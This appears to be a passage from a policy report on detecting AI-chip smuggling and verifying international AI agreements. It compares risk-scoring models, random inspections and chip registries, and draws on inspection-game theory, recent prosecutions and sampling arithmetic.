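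For example, one importer had made 59 declarations in the simulation by August 2017, eight of them fraudulent, and the agency had inspected none. An exploratory inspection then found fraud on an item worth $478. After retraining, the model picked out later frauds by the same importer, including one on goods worth $83,377. The mixed strategy reached 1,652 importers with this kind of sporadic fraud, and DATE alone reached 74 of them.

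How much to explore depends on the country. Mai, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, ran a similar simulation on four countries, with boosted trees in place of DATE, and tried random shares from 0% to 100%. They also built ADAPT, a method that adjusts the share each week according to the model's recent precision and the amount of drift. These are the scores for the last six months:

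| Country | Best random share | Trees alone | Best fixed mix | ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 20% | 26% | 30% | 30% |
| T | 10% | 10% | 45% | 39% |
| M | 0% | 96% | 96% | 87% |
| N | 0% | 87% | 87% | 86% |

In country C, the 20% mix averaged 26.6% over all the years, slightly less than the 27.8% for the trees alone, because it wasted inspections before 2018, when trade was stable. It took the lead only after the drift began. In country M, exploration never helped, and ADAPT lowered the agency's score by nine points. Kim and colleagues had found that 10% exploration did no harm in M, but they used another model and inspected 10% of shipments there, compared with 2% in the later study. An agency cannot know in advance whether exploration will help, but skipping it risks the larger loss. Unneeded exploration loses some detections, while in country T the lack of it left the model no better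 than random selection.

To measure drift, Mai and colleagues turned each declaration into 16 numbers and calculated how far a new batch lay from the declarations of the previous four weeks. In country T, the trees alone tended to perform worse when drift was high (a correlation of −0.55). Such a measure would probably miss deliberate adaptation by chip smugglers, because a few hundred shipments disguised as ordinary trade would hardly change the overall pattern.

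Neither simulation tested adaptation directly. The traders in the data had faced near-complete inspection, and none was reacting to the model. Kim and colleagues expected some importers to reverse-engineer the model, so one of their methods switches to random exploration whenever the model's recent results are poor. In country T, this method and two others that selected shipments the model was uncertain about did only slightly better than random choice, scoring 43% to 44% against 42%. Kim and colleagues advise agencies to start with a simple method.

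Random selection also has an advantage against new smuggling methods. Inspecting the shipments a model is least certain about helps it follow gradual changes near its dividing line between fraud and lawful trade. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) reports earlier research showing that random sampling copes better with changes far from that line. An example of such a change would be a respected data-centre firm starting to resell servers to China.

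BIS could not expect the gains seen in country T from randomizing a similar share of its own checks. If it chose 100 of its 1,000 yearly end-use checks at random, and 2% of buyers were diverting goods, those checks would find about two diverters, too few to retrain a model. Random checks would still make smuggling riskier, because smugglers could not rule them out by changing their paperwork.

### Why a partly random rule is harder to evade

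Game theorists have long studied this side of the problem through inspection games, including one between customs patrol boats and a smuggler that *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes. In the simplest version, as *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) sets it out, an offender gains g from a crime and pays a penalty p if inspected. With inspection probability y, the expected profit is

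g − y × p,

so the crime stops paying once y exceeds g/p. For a smuggler who stands to gain $1 million or lose $4 million, g = 1 and p = 5 (the difference between the two outcomes), which gives a threshold of 20%.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 shipments go to new companies and that an agency can inspect 300. If it always inspects the 300 with the highest scores, a smuggler who can get a shipment into the bottom 700 runs no risk of inspection. The agency could instead choose shipments at random, with a 50% chance of inspection for those going to new companies and 25% for all others. That also takes 300 inspections (100 plus 200), but smuggling then loses money on average in both groups. Even at the 25% rate, the smuggler's average result is 0.75 × $1 million − 0.25 × $4 million, a loss of $250,000.

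The lottery would let half of the shipments to new companies through unopened, so it could miss careless smugglers whom a fixed list would catch. It also depends on inspectors recognising what they find. If a fake installation fooled them half the time, the required inspection rate would double to 40%. BIS could hardly visit that share of buyers for every controlled product, but it might do so for the limited number of companies that buy AI servers in bulk.

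Announcing the inspection rate can help, as long as nobody can predict the individual visits. If smugglers and inspectors choose their actions at the same time, the equilibrium smuggling rate is k/r, where k is the cost of an inspection to the inspector and r is the reward for catching an offender. Doubling the penalty doesn't change this rate, because inspectors respond by inspecting half as often. An agency can push smuggling below k/r by committing to an inspection rate above g/p, where g is the smuggler's gain and p is the penalty, and keeping to it even when smuggling becomes rare.

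Buyers may also count visits. Suppose an inspector has one visit left and n months to go, and the penalty for a violation is F times the reward. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows that the best probability of visiting this month is then 1/(n + F). With 12 months left and F = 4, that is 1 in 16. The visit falls in each of the first 11 months with probability 1/16 and in the last with probability 5/16. The inspector tends to delay the visit because a buyer who knows that none remain can divert goods safely. If the inspector commits to this schedule, the buyer does best to obey the law as long as a visit remains. An agency should therefore keep buyers eligible for random selection after they pass an inspection.

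### Warning signs in the prosecutions

The US prosecutions of 2025 and 2026 give some idea of which signals smugglers leave. EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in five cases, with some guilty pleas and judgments. In one of the cases, a court has excluded key evidence. The details below are allegations unless a defendant has admitted them.

In the Super Micro case, the broker Ting-Wei Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). The third defendant remains at large.

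The Department of Justice alleges that false records named the Southeast Asian buyer as the end user of about $2.5 billion worth of servers, ordered in 2024 and 2025. Many of the servers went first from the United States to the manufacturer's facilities in Taiwan. The export declarations for those shipments would have shown a company sending its products to itself, so a model that scored only US declarations would have had few signs of smuggling to detect.

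The order volumes were a much better signal. Assuming each server costs $350,000 and draws 10 kilowatts, $2.5 billion buys about 7,000 servers, which need about 70 megawatts. The $510 million of servers that allegedly went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025 would need about 15 megawatts. Software that compared the manufacturer's sales ledger with the buyer's known data centres could have flagged the orders early, if the buyer lacked that capacity. Fortune (2026) reports that Super Micro had broken export rules before, but that is a weak signal because it would raise the risk score of every customer's order.

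The alleged deception also shows how smugglers can corrupt a model's labels. Prosecutors say the defendants set up thousands of non-working dummy servers where the buyer was supposedly storing the real ones. The manufacturer's compliance team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025, according to EconoTimes, although the real machines had allegedly gone to China. Prosecutors allege that Sun and others later put new labels and serial numbers on dummies before a Commerce Department inspection, and that Sun attended the inspection posing as a law firm's assistant.

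A model trained on the August audit would have learned to classify this kind of buyer as safe. The defendants could substitute cheap dummies for expensive servers because the auditors were looking only at the boxes. If the auditors had switched on a random selection of the machines, or required a signed reply from the chips inside, the defendants would have needed real servers.

EconoTimes describes four other matters, one of them in Taiwan:

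| Case | What prosecutors allege | Signal before the shipment | Could the next smuggler hide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampa | A property company with no completed deals bought processors bound for China | The purchase does not fit the business | Easily, with a more plausible company |
| Los Angeles | Shipments bound for China had papers for Malaysia or Singapore | Almost none in the declaration | It was already hidden |
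| Houston | A US warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with those of a brand that does not exist | An unknown brand, and perhaps an odd value or weight | Fairly easily |
| Keelung, Taiwan | 74 of 130 servers went to China | None obvious | Not from inspectors who test random machines |

The Tampa buyer is the best candidate for early detection. A company register and a few questions about its business would have exposed the mismatch between its property business and its purchases, though some property companies lawfully build data centres. DATE's strong results on first-time importers might carry over to such a buyer, but less to one that placed orders for two years. In Houston, a model could have checked the brand against a list of manufacturers. That check would also flag every lawful new brand, so the model would need other features too.

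In the Los Angeles case, a model would have needed information about the buyers. The Taiwanese case would have been hard to predict but easier to detect afterwards. If the other 56 servers were at the declared site, an inspector who asked to see three of the 130, chosen at random, would have found at least one missing about 92% of the time.

These judgements benefit from hindsight. To know whether any of the signals would have been useful, BIS would have to count how many lawful buyers shared them.

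### What adaptation costs the smuggler

Supporters of risk scoring can argue that it deters some smugglers, because having to buy an older company, rent a site and build replicas reduces their profit. These costs are proportionally higher for small operations. If a convincing front cost $1 million, it would be a third of the value of a $3 million consignment but only 0.04% of $2.5 billion. Targeting may therefore push smuggling towards fewer and larger schemes, which can better afford deception.

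Larger schemes also leave more evidence, because each new layer of concealment adds people who may talk and purchases that investigators can trace. Prosecutors say that the scheme in the Super Micro case involved company executives, brokers and a logistics firm, and that surveillance cameras recorded the relabelling. Sun's plea agreement requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask.

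Adaptation can even improve a model. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) proposes using people's responses to learn which features really affect the outcome. If an agency started to penalise new companies, and random checks then found more diversion among older ones, it would know that a company's age was only a stand-in for something else. The November licence rule took effect on a known date, so analysts could similarly look for buyers that changed their ownership, headquarters or delivery country soon afterwards, though many would have lawful reasons.

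These traces are useful only if officials act on them before smugglers change methods again. In the simulations, the agency retrained its model every week on new inspection results. The Super Micro scheme allegedly began around October 2023, but prosecutors didn't bring charges until March 2026, so a model trained only on public charges would have had no data on it for almost two and a half years.

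## How reliable monitoring must be for AI governance

Some smugglers will get past any system of checks, so governments have to decide how many misses they can accept. A government that wants to slow a rival's build-up of computing power benefits from every chip it stops. A government looking for a large hidden cluster of chips may need only one good lead, provided it comes in time. An international agreement on AI requires more reliable monitoring, because each government has to convince the others that it is not cheating.

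### How much undeclared computing power matters

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provided about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. If enforcement had stopped half of those chips, China would have had about a sixth less computing power. That would be useful to a government that only wants to slow China down, even though half the smuggling succeeded.

In 2023 CNAS set a much stricter goal, that ideally only tens or hundreds of chips a year would reach China, well below what a single AI lab needs. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000 chips, so even reducing the flow to 1,000 would require a 99.6% cut. DATE, the neural network for Nigerian customs, achieved 90% recall on past records, and only when it flagged a tenth of all declarations.

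Agreements on AI usually set their limits in training operations, the number of calculations used to build a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and ways to verify them. Four would ban training above a set number of operations, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. By the arithmetic in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026), about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could complete 10²⁷ operations in two years. At the same rate, 20 chips could complete 10²⁴ in that time. If monitors lost track of 20 chips, those chips could therefore be used to exceed the strictest limit, but they would hardly matter under the loosest.

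Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the strictest limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty covers any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which fit in two servers. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider only uses that take thousands of chips several months. They warn that rules on smaller uses could require intrusion into lower-performance clusters and even consumer hardware.

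But a developer can also spread a large training run over many small sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model, and the sites exchange updates from time to time. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates that a developer could violate the draft treaty this way with less than $2 million of unmonitored hardware, and that violating the EU's AI Act would take $31 million of hardware.

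### Moving 25,000 chips in 63 shipments

Suppose a smuggler wants to move 25,000 chips. With eight chips to a server and 50 servers to a shipment, that takes about 63 shipments. Customs inspects 5% of all shipments, and an inspection exposes a diversion 80% of the time, so officers catch any given shipment with a probability of 0.05 × 0.8 = 4%. The chance that they catch at least one is

1 − 0.96⁶³ ≈ 92%.

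Yet on average they stop only 4% of the chips, or about 1,000. The smuggler can make up the loss by ordering about 4% more.

A seizure might lead investigators to the rest of the scheme, but on average about 22 shipments carrying nearly 9,000 chips would get through before the first seizure. To stop half the chips at the border, officers would have to inspect 62.5% of the smuggler's shipments. A good risk score could help them do that while inspecting a smaller share of other shippers' shipments.

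The 92% also assumes that the outcome for one shipment tells us nothing about the next. Shipments in the same scheme are likely to share a route, a buyer and a disguise, and then the chance of a catch can be much lower:

| What the 63 shipments share | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the inspections | 92% |
| A disguise that fools every inspector (20% likely) or none | 77% |
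| A risk score, so that customs inspects all of them (5% likely) or none | 5% |
| Both the disguise and the risk score | 4% |

In every row, customs stops 4% of the chips on average. The rows differ in whether the catches are spread across many schemes or concentrated in a few. If a blind spot covers a smuggler's whole route, for instance because officers never open a trusted company's cargo, customs will catch none of the shipments, however many the smuggler sends.

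Choosing shipments at random solves the problem of the shared risk score, because no route is exempt from inspection. It does not help when shipments share the same disguise. If the boxes contain dummy servers, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case, inspectors who only count boxes will count the dummies as real servers, however many boxes they check.

### What 300 random checks can show

If 1% of delivered chips are missing, inspectors who check about 300 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, according to the formula behind CNAS's proposed inspections. If they find none missing, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are, whether the stock is 100,000 chips or 20 million.

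Sample inspections do not show that no chips are missing. The North American Plant Protection Organization makes the same point about border inspections for pests, where sampling can never prove that a pest is absent, only that it is rarer than some chosen level.

Nuclear inspectors start by deciding how large a loss would matter. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) judges a sample by its chance of finding at least one defective item when enough is missing to make up a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, according to Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*. Governments have not agreed on a significant quantity of AI chips, and the choice makes a huge difference to the work. For a stock of 20 million chips, close to the world total that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, the numbers are roughly these:

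| Smallest loss to detect | Random checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 200,000 chips (1%) | 300 |
| 10,000 chips | 6,000 |
| 1,000 chips | 60,000 |
| 16 chips | 3.4 million |

At the level of the draft treaty's 16 chips, inspectors would have to check about one chip in six.

More confidence, by contrast, is cheap. Going from a 90% to a 99% chance of detection only doubles the number of checks, because ln(0.01) is twice ln(0.1). This matters when the potential cheat is a government. Parshall uses a standard result from the theory of inspections, by which a rational actor cheats only if

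chance of getting caught < gain / (gain + penalty).

A smuggler who stands to gain $1 million or lose $4 million would be deterred by a 20% chance of getting caught. A government that valued a secret lead in AI at nine times the penalty would cheat unless its chance of getting caught was at least 90%.

All these figures assume that the inspector recognises a missing chip. Nuclear inspectors treat the chance of selecting an item and the chance of identifying a problem with it separately, as *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality* explains. If a fake fools the inspector half the time, the inspector needs about 600 checks instead of 300. If it always does, no number of checks is enough. A signed reply from the AI chip itself would guard against fakes.

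### Searching for sites instead of chips

An audit covers only the chips on its list. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Governments would have to find those by looking for the buildings that house them.

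Satellite monitoring is good at detecting large data centres. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that clusters of 10,000 H100s are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. They could not rule out that clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s would go undetected if someone did.

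For smaller sites, Parshall looks at electricity use. A site with 16 H100s draws about 26 kilowatts including cooling, roughly as much as 20 American homes, and it does so day and night. On its own meter it would stand out. It could hide behind the meter of a business that uses at least five times as much, and the United States has about 235,000 suitable hosts. Parshall calculates how many of these officials would have to visit at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one hidden site within two years:

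| Size of the secret training run | 16-chip sites needed | Random visits per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10²⁷ operations | 1,313 | 267 |

A larger run is easier to find because it needs more sites, and finding any one of them can reveal the run. Even the 24,112 visits are fewer than the roughly 30,000 inspections the US workplace safety agency makes each year. But the table is based on every visit to a hidden site succeeding. If half of them failed, the number of visits needed would roughly double.

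A risk score could greatly reduce the number of visits this search requires. Suppose a model narrowed the 235,000 hosts to a list of 23,500 that still included 90% of the hidden sites. For the run of 10²⁶ operations, officials would then need about 300 visits a year instead of 2,649. But if the evaders knew which businesses were left off the list, they could hide there, and visits to the listed hosts would find nothing.

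Parshall's method also assumes that inspectors trust the electricity meters. A government investigating sites on its own territory can arrange that, but a foreign government may suspect that someone has altered the readings.

### Convincing another government

In the framework of Baker and colleagues, a government that wants to verify another's compliance has to establish four things:

- The other side has described its declared computing truthfully.
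- That computing follows the rules.
- Its declared data centres do no undeclared work on the side.
- It has no undeclared clusters.

A cheater will choose whichever monitoring method is easiest to evade, so monitoring as a whole is about as reliable as its weakest method. Tracking shipments helps only with undeclared clusters. Baker and colleagues give 90% confidence as an example of the level a government might accept.

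Suppose the United States and China agreed to declare all their large clusters, and the US government announced that its secret risk model had found no undeclared ones in the United States. China would have little reason to believe the claim. The model might be poor or designed to ignore certain companies, and the US government would have supplied the records and labels. It could let Chinese experts test the model, but anyone who learned how the model worked could also learn how to evade it. A US accusation against China would be no more convincing if it rested only on a high score from the model.

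The same model could still be useful to American enforcement officials. They can see whether inspections based on it find anything, and stop using it if not. They also don't need to persuade anyone else before choosing which shipment to open.

Two governments can draw a random sample of chips to inspect in a way both can check. Each seals a secret number. They then open both numbers, and the sum determines the sample. Neither can steer the result, because neither knew the other's number when it chose its own. If inspectors from both sides then examine the same chips, both governments can accept a clean result without trusting anyone's software.

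Sampling chips for inspection requires a list of chips that both sides accept. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that an international group of governments monitor chip factories and maintain a directory of chip owners. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training. Inspectors would sample chips, check that they were where the directory listed them, and compare the fingerprints with the owner's training records.

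To catch an illegal training run with probability p, the inspectors need to sample

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q × (1 − e^(−fm))) × m/T

chips in each monitoring period of m days. Here T is the length of the run in days, f is the average number of fingerprints a chip saves per day, and q is the share of all chips that take part. If the run needs H operations and each of the C chips can do a operations a day, q is at least H/(aTC). The expression in brackets, 1 − e^(−fm), is the chance that a participating chip saved at least one fingerprint during the period.

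With 10 million H100s in the world, inspectors would need only 58 samples a year for a 90% chance of catching a training run of 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations. They would need about 77,000 for a run of 10²⁵ operations and 2.4 million for one the size of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. For a future stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates that catching a run of 10²⁵ operations would take 232,000 samples a year. At 1,000 samples per inspector, that would require about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 active inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

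Shavit notes that the IAEA keeps some of its methods secret, and that AI inspectors could do the same with some of their tests. A cheat would then have to file its training records before knowing what the inspectors would look for. A secret risk score could also help a government choose sites for extra visits, if the agreement allowed it to request them. The other parties would not have to trust the score, because they could examine what the visits found.

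Intelligence agencies already play a similar role in nuclear inspections, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. Baker and colleagues call evidence from these agencies "harder for third parties to verify". They suggest that a third country might still rely on the United States to watch China, and on China to watch the United States, since each would want to expose the other. If a capable rival made no accusation, that would be some evidence of compliance. An accusation would be harder to judge, because the rival may gain from making it.

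Governments can also compare records from both ends of a sale. According to the IAEA's glossary, states under one nuclear arrangement report exports of reactor-grade graphite and heavy water above certain amounts, and the importing state confirms receipt on request. Under a similar rule for AI chips, both governments would have to explain any mismatch in their records. Rehman argues that the Chip Security Act's optional record of exported chips should be compulsory, partly because it could later help verify a treaty.

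### What false alarms cost

A wrongly flagged shipment loses value while it is delayed. Fifty servers at $350,000 each are worth $17.5 million. If the performance that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, as CNAS estimated in 2023, hardware loses about 0.7% of its value each week, so a one-week delay costs the owner about $116,000. Delaying 1,000 such lawful shipments a year by a week each would cost $116 million, about ten times what CNAS expected its registry and inspection programme to cost the government.

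Checking a single chip from a delivered server is much less disruptive than holding 50 servers at the border. Random checks also spread the burden over all owners. A risk score repeatedly flags the same kinds of company, such as new firms in Malaysia, so honest companies that resemble smugglers bear more of the burden.

False alarms also burden transit countries, whose officials have to open the cargo and whose ports lose business if traders choose quicker routes. BIS relies on these countries for its end-use checks, so too many false alarms could lose it their help with real cases. CNAS proposed that the United States encourage nine countries and territories, including Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan, to run their own checks on buyers, perhaps in return for trade benefits. Local officials would then have more say over which companies to check.

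Even a low error rate becomes a problem when inspectors repeat a test often. If an agreement covered 100 data centres and a monthly test of each wrongly signalled a violation 1% of the time, inspectors would get about 12 false alarms a year. Parshall calculates that if monitors on 200,000 American power lines each raised one false alarm a day, officials would receive about 6 million a month.

Inspectors could require a second test before making an accusation. If its errors were independent of the first test's, inspectors would falsely accuse one of the 100 data centres about once in eight years. But they would also miss more real violations. If each test catches 90% of them, only 81% trigger both.

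Baker and colleagues recommend a gradual response to ambiguous evidence. The inspecting side would first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site more closely, and finally request more intrusive checks. In an extreme case, it could demand that the other side switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation, at a high economic cost. A risk score might justify a question or a visit, but it would be a poor reason to shut down a data centre, because most flags are wrong when violations are rare.

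### Scores, random checks and tracking compared

Suppose the smuggler's 63 shipments are among 1,260 that pass through customs in a year, and officers can inspect 63 of the 1,260. A risk score makes officers six times as likely to pick a diverted shipment as a random draw would, which is roughly DATE's result in the country where it did worst. Inspecting a diverted shipment still exposes the diversion 80% of the time.

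| How officers choose 63 inspections | Diverted shipments stopped if the score works | Chance of any catch if the smuggler can evade the score |
|---|---|---|
| All by score | About 15 | 0% |
| All at random | 2 or 3 | 92% |
| 50 by score, 13 at random | 12 or 13 | About 41% |

For slowing a rival's build-up, scoring alone is much better than random inspection alone, as long as the score works. The mixture of the two results in slightly fewer seizures but offers some protection against a blind spot in the score. It would not satisfy a treaty partner, because it has only a 41% chance of exposing a scheme that moves enough chips for a run of 10²⁷ operations.

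With a registry, investigators can keep searching after the chips have left the port. If the smuggler's 25,000 chips came from a registered stock of 1 million, 119 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Location verification would extend the search to every chip, and a risk score would rank the unanswered queries. A mistake in the score would waste some of the investigators' time but would not hide the loss, because the random checks do not depend on the score.

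Another government might still distrust the location checks. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the main weaknesses of security features inside chips. China, for example, could suspect that an American chip reports more than its location. Rival governments would still find physical inspections of randomly chosen chips more convincing.

The combination is also weaker against chips that never entered the registry, including older chips and those made in China, and it does not show who rents a registered chip. Even so, Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider tracking chips more promising than searching for covert data centres. They would locate existing chips once, through declarations and inspections, and then monitor them. Koopmanschap and Barten add that tracking new chips still works when the limit on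 training is low, whereas searching for hidden sites does not. The difficulty is the chips that exist before tracking begins, since a million untracked chips would be 50 times the number needed for a two-year training run of 10²⁷ operations.

Rahman would cover that gap by combining registries with whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and conventional intelligence. Large AI projects have involved many potential whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 529 to Meta's Llama 3. A secret project could use a smaller, carefully vetted team, and it will need fewer people as AI does more of the engineering.
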